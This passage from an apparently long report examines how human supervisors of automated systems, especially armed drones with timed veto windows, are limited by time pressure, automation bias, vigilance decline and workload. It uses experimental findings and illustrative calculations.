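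Decisions were poor after 1-second clips. After clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75 to 80 per cent when there was one. Longer clips within that range hardly improved accuracy when there was a hazard. Lu and colleagues suggest this was because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only near the end of the clip.

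The same can happen in a veto window. Suppose the message about friendly troops arrives 20 seconds into the drone's 30-second window, and cancelling the strike takes 3 seconds. The supervisor then has at most 7 seconds to notice the message, connect it to the strike and decide.

A driver who is asked to take over knows that the machine has reached its limits and that something needs attention. A drone supervisor doesn't get that warning, because a veto announcement looks the same whether the action is right or wrong. But a supervisor who has been following the mission doesn't have to work out the situation from nothing, as people watching a new clip do. Which effect is larger will depend on how much other work the supervisor has.

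### What a deadline does to accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off, and *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes it as a consistent finding in experiments where people search for something under time pressure.

Luggage screening is fairly close to a veto, since the screener has to spot the rare item that should not go through. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants searched for targets under low or high time pressure, with and without an automated aid. They were right 90.4 per cent of the time under low pressure and 83.7 per cent under high pressure. The additional errors were mainly missed targets, as accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when a target was present and by 4.0 points when there was none. If the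 same pattern holds for vetoes, a short window will lead to some more needless vetoes but a larger increase in missed ones.

Short time limits reduce detection most in hard cases. Lu and colleagues' 2017 article cites a study in which radiologists who saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 per cent of the obvious cancers and 74 per cent of the subtle ones. Similarly, a supervisor with a short veto window may have time to notice that a drone is aiming at the wrong town, but not that it is aiming at the wrong truck.

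Time pressure can also push people towards one answer. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with a target time of 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. They showed no reliable bias at 8 and 6 seconds, but leaned towards "same person" at 4 and 2 seconds. A bias towards "same person" is worrying when a supervisor has to confirm that the person on the screen is the one on a target list.

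The bias doesn't always favour letting an action go ahead. In Lu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, some clips could end safely only if the driver steered into the one free lane. Participants gave 62 wrong answers to these clips, and in 50 of them they chose to brake, which would have softened the crash but not prevented it. A hurried supervisor might cancel by default in the same way. The experiments don't show which habit would be more common with a real veto.

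Answers given just before a deadline can be little better than guesses. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* reports a study in which people had 1.5 seconds to judge the direction of movement on a screen. They missed only about 0.5 per cent of the deadlines, but their accuracy had fallen to 48 per cent by the deadline, about what they would have scored by guessing. Checking only whether they answered on time would not have revealed this drop.

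Part of the cause is that people settle for less evidence. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* found that, among answers that took equally long, those given under tighter deadlines were less accurate. Simulations in which people under pressure needed less evidence before deciding could reproduce this. The decisions in both experiments were much simpler than a veto, so the pattern is more likely than the exact times to apply to vetoes.

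Even a generous time limit may make decisions worse. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports an experiment with Raven's Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Accuracy and confidence were lower with a 20-minute limit than with no limit, although 20 minutes was comfortable for most participants. A visible countdown might affect supervisors the same way, which would be a reason to test a new veto window with the countdown running.

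*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest when given 3 seconds' warning, but most safely and with the least effort when given 7. Rewarding supervisors for quick answers may therefore make their judgement worse.

### How long the window has to be

The following illustrative calculation uses assumed numbers, chosen to roughly match the driving research. They are not measurements of people supervising weapons.

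Suppose a supervisor spends 7 seconds noticing the announcement and cancelling the action. Suppose also that the time needed for a sound judgement follows a log-normal distribution, with a median of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The logarithms of the times then follow a bell curve, while the times themselves have a long tail of slow cases. About two-thirds of judgements take between 7 and 20 seconds, and one in twenty takes more than 27.

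A skewed curve of this kind is a reasonable choice. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted their 520 averages better than a normal one, although those averages came from different experiments, not from one supervisor's judgements.

If *u* is the usable time in seconds, the share of judgements that finish in time is

share finished = Φ(ln(*u* / 12) / 0.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 20-second window, *u* is 13. The logarithm of 13/12 is 0.08, dividing by 0.5 gives 0.16, and 56 per cent of the curve lies below 0.16.

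| Veto window | Usable time | Judgements finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 23 seconds | 90% |
| 20 seconds | 13 seconds | 56% |
| 15 seconds | 8 seconds | 21% |
| 12 seconds | 5 seconds | 4% |

Halving the window from 30 seconds to 15 cuts the share of finished judgements by more than three-quarters. The 7 lost seconds stay the same, so the time for judgement falls from 23 seconds to 8. Because a few judgements are slow, 99 per cent would finish only with a window of about 45 seconds.

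Supervisors can still misjudge an action when they have time to finish assessing it. If they recognise 90 per cent of wrong actions when they finish, and never cancel when they don't, they will stop about 81 per cent of wrong actions with a 30-second window and 19 per cent with a 15-second one.

Real supervisors would not behave quite like this, because they would see the countdown and hurry. Some would process information faster, which Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the causes of adapting, and failing to adapt, to time pressure*, found is one way people adapt to time pressure. Others would guess. A 15-second window would then produce more answers than the table suggests, but many of them would be hurried. The calculation also assumes that only one action is waiting and that the 7 lost seconds never vary.

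An average is a poor basis for setting a window. With these assumptions, the median judgement plus the lost time comes to 19 seconds, so a 19-second window would cut off half of all judgements. A later section covers the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which showed the consequences of relying on an assumed response time.

Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long a driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. They prefer a warning that adapts to the driver and the situation, because a fixed one will be too short for some people and too long for others. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings allowed an average of 6.00 seconds beyond the average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. So even in driving, most of the recommended time comes after a typical driver first reacts.

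Making every window very long doesn't fully solve the problem either. A longer window gives the supervisor a chance to judge, but they may spend it on other tasks. Liang and colleagues found that results get worse when the warning is much longer than necessary, partly because drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm. Tan and Zhang's participants put off taking over when they had more time.

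### Displays that shorten the judgement

A designer who can't lengthen the veto window can try to help the supervisor notice and cancel the action sooner, or reach a sound judgement sooner. The table below extends the illustrative calculation to both changes. The first cuts the time lost to noticing and cancelling from 7 seconds to 3, and the second cuts the median judgement time from 12 seconds to 8.

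| Veto window | Original assumptions | 3 seconds lost instead of 7 | Median judgement of 8 seconds instead of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 20 seconds | 56% | 76% | 83% |
| 15 seconds | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 seconds | 4% | 28% | 17% |

Reducing the lost time helps more in a very short window, but speeding up the judgement helps more in a longer one because it also shortens the slow cases. Even with either change, a 12-second window is too short for most judgements.

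The evidence on noticing is fairly good. Besides the pooled results on sound and vibration, Tan and Zhang list an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in which drivers responded to a visual request in 2.29 seconds on average and to a sound in 1.54 seconds. The standard deviation was 1.71 seconds for the visual request and 0.63 seconds for the sound. The sound therefore helped most with the slow responses, which are likely to use up a veto window.

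To speed up the judgement, the display should put what the supervisor needs to check beside the countdown. The MIT countdown box left out the order withdrawing a target, which appeared only in the chat window. A better box for the drone might show:

- **The reason for the action:** "Vehicle matches the description in this morning's order."
- **Recent changes:** "Friendly troops' boundary moved 4 minutes ago."
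- **Contrary evidence:** "Last clear image is 9 minutes old. The second camera did not confirm the match."

The reason alone would give the supervisor only the case for firing. The other two lines show what might make the strike wrong, so the supervisor doesn't have to search several screens for it. The computer only has to show that something near the target has changed since the plan was made, not determine whether the boundary change matters.

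Inagaki similarly recommends that the interface of an automated vehicle let people see the basis for the machine's judgement, its intentions, its limits and its current state, and help them share its view of the situation. In one of his examples of a timed veto, an aircraft detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure, warns the crew and starts a countdown to an emergency descent. Showing a pressure reading from an independent sensor beside the countdown would let the pilots check the main reason for the descent at a glance.

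The closest tests of such displays are again about cars. In *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, Sekadakis compared a basic interface with one that used images, sound and touch, tracked the driver's eyes and adapted its feedback. With the richer interface, drivers noticed the request to take over sooner but then took longer to do so. They were also less distracted and had fewer close calls. They seem to have used the time they saved to respond more carefully, which is what a veto display should aim for. But the two interfaces differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show which feature helped.

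Other results are mixed. In the analysis of 51 studies, take-over times were 14.8 per cent shorter with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. Lu and colleagues' 2020 article cites an experiment in which a strip of lights showed drivers the state of the automation and possible hazards. Drivers with the strip looked at the road more and were less likely to slam on the brakes as their first response. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating the direction of the hazard did not make drivers respond faster on average, but noted that they could still improve what drivers do next.

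None of these experiments showed contrary evidence or recent changes beside a countdown, so we don't know how much this information would improve veto decisions. It could even make them worse if the display draws attention to the wrong thing. The MIT group's forecast of busy periods was meant to help, but the people who had it performed worst. Every extra line beside the countdown also takes time to read, so a designer should keep only the lines that could change the decision.

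## Why do supervisors let wrong actions pass?

A longer veto window helps only if the supervisor uses it to check the action. Supervisors often don't, even with plenty of time. The machine is usually right, so checking rarely finds an error, and people are poor at spotting rare events. Doing nothing is also easier than objecting. Most objections turn out to be mistaken, which discourages supervisors from making more.

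### Relying on a machine that is usually right

People tend to watch a reliable machine less closely than they should, which psychologists call complacency. Complacency overlaps with automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in which both appeared.

Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

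The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these wrong instructions on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students guessed that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Warning supervisors that a machine makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

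The aid raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. An employer who looked only at that score would not see that students using the aid missed more than thirteen times as many of the events it failed to announce.

The wrong instructions are more like a missed veto, because the students followed them despite evidence on the screen that the machine was wrong. Following the machine is even easier under management by exception, because the supervisor only has to do nothing, whereas the students had to press a button.

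A supervisor might let a wrong action pass because they never look at the contrary evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in but decide that the machine must be right. Later simulator experiments found signs of all three. Putting contrary evidence beside the countdown should help a supervisor who would otherwise not look at it, but it does little for one who sees the evidence and trusts the machine more.

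An experiment on the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile tested what happens when the person has information that the computer lacks. Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia had to redirect missiles in flight to a newly discovered target. They chose a missile from a printed grid, once with symbols ranking the computer's suggestions and once without. For half the students, intelligence that the computer could not take into account made its suggestion wrong.

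The suggestions made the students faster (p < 0.001) but not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.222). Students who saw a wrong suggestion made more errors than those who saw a right one (p = 0.024), and they took no longer to decide. If they had noticed the conflict and thought it over, they would probably have slowed down. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the cases with a wrong suggestion also contained extra intelligence and may have been harder even without the suggestion. But the designers were worried enough to leave the suggestions out of their next prototype.

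Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The drone supervisors at MIT had many competing tasks, which is one reason Cummings and Mitchell suspected automation bias in the supervisors' wrong firings.

Supervisors are also more likely to let a wrong action pass when it is weakly announced. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, put ten pilots in a flight simulator whose autopilot sometimes changed course of action by itself. When the aircraft came close to its maximum speed, the autopilot started a climb, and the only notice was a changed figure in red on the main flight display. Eight of the ten pilots did not notice, which led to a potential collision with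 another aircraft. All ten noticed when the autopilot later disconnected itself, but three handled it wrongly. All ten also noticed when the autopilot levelled off instead of descending, but only one reported understanding why.

The pilots' experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 flying hours, so they were not all beginners. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes from an aviation case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

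### Long watches and rare errors

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. He had people stare for two hours at a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, and report the few times it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, with little change after that. The jumps were easy to see, but people had become worse at watching for them.

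A drone supervisor has more varied work than Mackworth's volunteers, which may help them stay alert. The decline in attention probably matters most on quiet shifts, when the supervisor sees one correct planned action after another and nothing else happens.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools among other objects in a task modelled on airport luggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

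This makes a supervisor less useful as the machine improves. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 actions and Wolfe's miss rates apply to its supervisor. If 100 actions are wrong, the supervisor misses 16 per cent of them, so 16 go ahead. If only 10 are wrong, the supervisor misses 30 per cent, so 3 go ahead. The better machine is still much safer, but a designer who assumed the supervisor would still catch 84 per cent of errors would expect only 1.6 to go ahead.

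*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a similar finding, that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A machine that sometimes performs badly gives its supervisor a reason to keep checking.

Reynolds's students probably benefited from this because their software often made mistakes. They might have been much worse at finding errors in software that was right 99 per cent of the time. A training exercise with a wrong action every few minutes has the same weakness, because it tests supervisors while frequent errors keep them looking.

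### Why silence is the easy answer

People tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42 per cent when they had to opt in, 82 per cent when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79 per cent when there was no default. Switching took almost no effort, so inconvenience alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

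These percentages don't carry over to vetoes, because organ donation is a matter of personal preference and nobody was trying to catch an error. But the likely reasons for the effect also apply to vetoes. People may treat a default as a recommendation, and in a timed veto it usually is one, because the machine has selected the action. Someone who is undecided also ends up with the default when time runs out.

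The risk of blame also discourages supervisors from vetoing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Under management by exception, a missed veto is inaction, while a needless veto is an action attributable to the supervisor. If the drone hits the wrong truck, the supervisor can say that the computer chose it, but a supervisor who cancels a strike and lets the right truck escape made that decision alone.

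Under management by consent, approving the strike is itself an action, so the same tendency should make supervisors more careful about approving it. This is an inference from research on moral judgement. Reynolds's comparison of the two rules does not support this inference, but the students in that study faced little consequence for a mistake.

Organisations can also make it normal for supervisors not to intervene. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the 2003 Patriot missile accidents partly to the established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

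### Most vetoes are mistaken

Even a careful supervisor will veto more right actions than wrong ones if wrong actions are rare enough. Suppose 1 per cent of a machine's actions are wrong, and the supervisor vetoes 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 actions, the supervisor vetoes 8 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 right ones, so about 14 per cent of the vetoes are justified.

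In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong actions that the supervisor vetoes and *f* the share of right actions that they veto,

share of vetoes justified = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the numbers above, the share of vetoes that are justified is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 14 per cent. A supervisor with the same skill would be justified in 64 per cent of vetoes if 10 per cent of actions were wrong, and in under 2 per cent if 0.1 per cent were wrong.

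For every wrong strike a supervisor stops, they also stop about six right ones, and each of these may bring a complaint from a commander whose target escaped. Failing to veto a wrong strike brings less feedback, because the mistake may come to light weeks later or never. The supervisor learns that their doubts are usually unfounded and starts to object only when they are nearly certain.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a rough estimate of how many more wrong actions pass when a supervisor vetoes less readily. Suppose each action leaves the supervisor with some doubt, which is higher on average for wrong actions, and they veto when the doubt exceeds a threshold. If doubt about right actions and doubt about wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width, the curves for the supervisor above are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The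 table keeps that distance constant and raises the threshold.

| Share of right actions vetoed | Needless vetoes per 1,000 actions | Wrong actions stopped, out of 10 | Share of vetoes justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 8.0 | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | 5.6 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |

As the supervisor vetoes fewer actions, a larger share of the vetoes is justified. In the bottom row, nearly three-quarters are justified and few people have reason to complain, but more than seven of the ten wrong actions go ahead. A manager who rated supervisors by the share of their vetoes that were justified would reward the one who stops the fewest wrong actions.

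Whether the 14 per cent is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The supervisor in the top row does better than one who never objects if a missed veto is at least about six times as bad as a needless one. A strike on friendly troops is surely more than six times as bad as a delayed strike on a real target. But if the drone is only taking photographs, a missed veto might mean a useless picture and a needless veto might mean a lost opportunity. In that case, the supervisor would do better to object less.

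An organisation that wants supervisors to keep using their veto should tell them in advance that most of their vetoes will be mistaken. Otherwise, supervisors are likely to take complaints about mistaken vetoes as evidence that they are bad at the job.

### Too early or too late

The calculation treats each veto as a yes-or-no choice made at one moment, but supervisors also have to choose when to step in. They have little evidence early on, and waiting for better evidence leaves them less time to act. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control when the industry was planning to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

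No such system existed, so the researchers built a mock-up. Four working controllers, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience, sat with an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher in front of a drawn radar display. The group had extracts from an invented future rulebook and a series of incidents to solve together. The researchers set no hard time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many possibilities as it could.

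In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio near the point where two streams of traffic crossed. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had failed too, so nobody could establish its height. The group also disagreed about whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or carry on to its home base.

One controller proposed taking control of every approaching aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Another replied that this would be "a mad scramble". They considered having all the pilots announce their manoeuvres before making them, but a controller dealing with an emergency could not have coped with the messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have left others flying freely close by, which might have made a collision more likely. They could have broadcast a warning, but they didn't know what to warn the pilots about. One of them then asked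 whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have all the parameters.

Dekker and Woods describe controllers as being in a double bind over when to intervene. Early on, controllers don't know which aircraft will be affected, so they have to restrict many of them. That slows traffic, adds to their own work and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. If they wait, they can tell which aircraft are in danger, but they then have to give a few pilots detailed instructions while the situation worsens. By the time a controller understands the situation, there may be little useful left to do.

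An automatic alarm moves the threshold for intervening from the controller's judgment into software, but someone still has to decide where to set it. An early alarm will often sound before there is a good reason to act, and controllers will know things about the situation that it doesn't take into account. If the alarm sounds late, the controller takes over when things are already going badly.

Alarms also tend to detect what Dekker and Woods call anomalies, when supervisors need to know about exceptions. The controllers knew about the radio failure, an anomaly, from the start. To tell whether there was an exception, they had to judge whether the other pilots would cope with the failure. Likewise, software can easily alert a drone supervisor that friendly troops have moved, but it is harder to tell whether the drone's plan already allows for the move.

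Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that keeps reporting how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that the supervisor can ask why and step in gradually. A drone might show that its confidence in a target match has fallen from 95 to 70 per cent over the past two minutes. The supervisor could then start checking well before the veto window opens, instead of judging the match from scratch when the red box appears.

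They doubt that experience would remove the dilemma. After a close call, controllers would probably start intervening earlier. But when controllers intervene early, nobody finds out whether they needed to. Controllers might then drift back to waiting, until the next close call. A drone supervisor who cancels a strike can face the same problem if nobody later checks what the target was.

The study shows how the dilemma arises but not how often it leads to a bad outcome, since it records a discussion among six people over still pictures. A late objection is also easier to carry out under a timed veto than in air traffic control, because cancelling usually takes one button press. There is some support from real workplaces, though. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their own actions would interfere with the machine's corrections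 and frequently left faults to get worse.

### Training, accountability and experience

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and all had the automated aid. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, another that they must, and a third that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two specific kinds of error as a result. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

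Only the lesson about automation bias made a difference. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, or 43%. This was about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with the ordinary training, who learned that they could check. Students who learned that they must check followed 3.31. The lesson did not help with events that the aid failed to announce. The students used the lesson within the hour, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

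Neither the "Verify" label nor a second person had any effect. The result for pairs is surprising, since two people should have twice the chance of noticing an error. But the second person also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A partner whose only job was to check the machine might have done better.

Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their review, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate. A reduction of a third is worth a short lesson, but relying on it would be unwise where a single missed veto could kill people.

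A sense of accountability can be hard to impose on supervisors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes went wrong. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable.

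In some jobs, experience helps people reject wrong advice from automation, but only partly. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20 and 45 per cent. In some research on pilots, however, the experienced ones were more likely to miss problems that the automation didn't flag.

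People who know a little about AI may be more prone to rely on it too much than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft, and some could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most.

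Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a brief introduction to AI could turn a sceptical supervisor into an overconfident one. The survey can't establish that, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and may have differed in other ways. The respondents' trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected their answers.

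In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers thought cadets might rely on the machine more than the public, because officers are under pressure to act fast, or less, because cadets learn about military technology and expect to use it in combat. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

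This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the training was responsible, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more conscientious ones. The public had also answered at least two years before the cadets, when few people had much experience of AI chatbots.

Both surveys also made it easier to reject the machine's answer than a veto does. Respondents answered first and their answer stood unless they changed it, whereas under management by exception the machine's answer comes first and stands unless the supervisor cancels it. A test closer to management by exception would show cadets the machine's identification immediately, start a countdown and count how many wrong identifications they cancel.

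## How many actions can one supervisor watch?

How many actions one supervisor can watch depends mostly on how often they come up and how long each takes to judge. The number of machines is a poorer guide. In experiments, people have managed from one to about 15 drones, with the highest numbers in jobs that required few decisions.

### Overlapping windows

Suppose three drones announce a strike at the same moment, each with a veto window of 30 seconds. The supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice the announcements and 12 seconds to judge each strike. A cancellation needs 3 seconds to take effect, so the supervisor has to press cancel within 27 seconds. The first judgement is finished after 16 seconds, which leaves 11 seconds to judge the second strike, one second too few, and no time for the third.

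All three countdowns started at 30 and ran at the same speed, but the usable time was 23 seconds for the first strike, 11 for the second and zero for the third.

The Air Force's 2004 follow-up experiment tested shorter windows for overriding the computer. By Mitchell and colleagues' account, each participant supervised four drones under varying time limits. Performance still did not differ between management by consent and management by exception, but shorter limits under exception raised workload and worsened performance. These two results probably explain why later researchers summarised the experiment in conflicting ways. Participants also tended to carry out an announced action themselves instead of letting the computer do it, so management by exception may have saved them little work.

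### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can run effectively. The original formula uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to put it right.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can run alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 4/1 + 1 = 5 drones. While the supervisor helps one drone, the other four fly by themselves. This is a theoretical maximum, because it assumes that the drones need help in perfect rotation, that the supervisor notices each one immediately, and that the supervisor is busy every second of the shift.

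Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting for the supervisor to start helping it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 1 minute, the same supervisor can run 4/2 + 1 = 3 drones. Cummings and Mitchell applied both formulas to the busy missions in the MIT experiment and found that including the waits lowered the estimates by 36 to 67 per cent, with the smallest drop in the management-by-exception group. Each figure is based on three people, and they present the new formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

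*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested both formulas. Twelve people directed 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on camera. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. Participants did best with four to six robots. With more, they collected few or no extra objects and lost more robots.

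The original formula's estimates varied with team size. They were about right when based on teams of six or eight robots, but too low when based on smaller teams. The estimates varied because neglect time depended on the person as well as the robot. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, while people with eight left them alone until they arrived. The formula with waiting time gave more consistent estimates, but they were all too low. Neither formula can replace a test with the number of machines the supervisor will have.

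### Why the drones were waiting

Mitchell and colleagues sorted the waits in their experiment into three kinds. In an interaction wait, the participant was already working on the drone's problem. In a queueing wait, the participant was busy with another drone and then went straight to this one. In the third kind, which the researchers attributed to a lack of situation awareness, the participant didn't realise the drone needed attention.

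| Reason for waiting | Share in calm missions | Share in busy missions |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of situation awareness | 63% | 72% |
| Queueing | 5% | 11% |
| Interaction | 32% | 17% |

Most of the waiting therefore happened because nobody had noticed the problem. These waits also had the strongest correlation with scores (−0.89, against −0.59 for queueing). Part of that correlation is built in, since a drone that circles unnoticed misses its targets.

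The experimenters had to infer participants' awareness from their actions, so they recorded a lack of awareness when a drone had a problem and the participant was not working on anything. Someone who had seen two problems and was deciding which to fix first could have counted as unaware of both. The participants were also new to the system, and Mitchell and colleagues expect that training would reduce the waits caused by a lack of awareness, but that these would still be the largest kind. They conclude that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous the vehicles are.

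A supervisor's lack of awareness does more damage under management by exception, because an announced strike goes ahead if the supervisor doesn't notice it. Failing to notice that a drone needs a new route may only make the drone arrive late.

### What overloaded people did

Mitchell and colleagues found that some participants became overwhelmed in the busy missions. Some of these gave up on one or more drones and concentrated on the rest, while others tried to keep all four going and missed most of their deadlines.

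One participant became confused about the route for a single drone, tried several wrong routes and then abandoned the drone. It circled for over seven minutes and missed its last three targets, but two of the other drones stayed close to their planned routes. Another participant left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, then tried to rescue its schedule while running the other three. One of those three flew through a threat area, and two of them missed targets. After the participant gave up on the first drone, the other three did much better.

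Dropping a drone was the better response in that experiment, because an abandoned drone mostly wasted time. Dropping one is much riskier under management by exception, because the drone will carry out each action it announces. The supervisor needs a quick way to put a drone on hold before turning away from it.

### A queue of actions

A simple model shows how quickly a supervisor falls behind. Suppose judgements take 12 seconds on average and each action has 30 seconds of usable time if the supervisor is free. The model is the standard one for a single queue with one server, and it assumes that:

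- actions arrive at random, at a steady average rate;
- judgement times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long;
- the supervisor sees every announcement, takes them in order and finishes each judgement, even if the window has closed;
- the supervisor has no other work.

If the supervisor can judge *μ* actions a minute, *λ* actions arrive each minute and the usable time is *t* minutes, then

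share not judged in time = e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*)

Here *μ* is 5 and *t* is 0.5. With two actions a minute, the share is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. The table also shows what happens if two of the assumptions change.

| Actions a minute | Utilisation | Not judged in time | If every judgement takes exactly 12 seconds | If the supervisor drops an action when its window closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 1% | 11% |
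| 2 | 40% | 22% | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% | 46% | 24% |

Utilisation is the share of the supervisor's time taken up by tasks. At four actions a minute, the supervisor in the model has a utilisation of 80% but still fails to judge most actions in time. The supervisor is idle when no action is waiting, and can't save that time for when many actions arrive at once.

When actions are infrequent, the share that goes unjudged depends mainly on how much judgement times vary. Under the exponential assumption, even a lone action has an 8 per cent chance of needing more than 30 seconds. Real judgement times do vary, though probably less than this assumes. At four actions a minute, however, about half go unjudged even if every judgement takes the same time.

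The last column shows the benefit of giving up on an action that can no longer be stopped. Finishing the judgement takes time that the supervisor could spend on the next action. Giving up may be hard, since the MIT participants often kept requesting delays when they would have done better to give up on the target. A display could help by moving expired actions to a separate list for later review.

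The model also shows why the original fan-out formula overestimates how many drones one supervisor can handle when the task is vetoing actions. If each drone announces an action every 4 minutes and each action takes 12 seconds to judge, the formula gives a fan-out of 20. Twenty drones would announce five actions a minute, which is as many as the supervisor can judge without a break, and the queue would keep growing. Sixteen drones would announce four actions a minute, and 61 per cent would go unjudged, compared with 14 per cent for four drones.

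For comparison, the MIT exception group could expect about 1.3 announcements a minute, along with all their other work.

Real supervisors could do worse than the model suggests, because actions often come in bunches, for instance when several drones reach their targets together. The model also assumes that the supervisor notices everything, but in the MIT experiment failures to notice caused far more waiting than queues did.

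### Is 70 per cent utilisation the limit?

Designers often hear that people should not be busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Mitchell and colleagues cited this figure in 2005 as a finding of earlier research, and in 2008 Cummings and Mitchell wrote that several studies had shown significantly worse performance above it.

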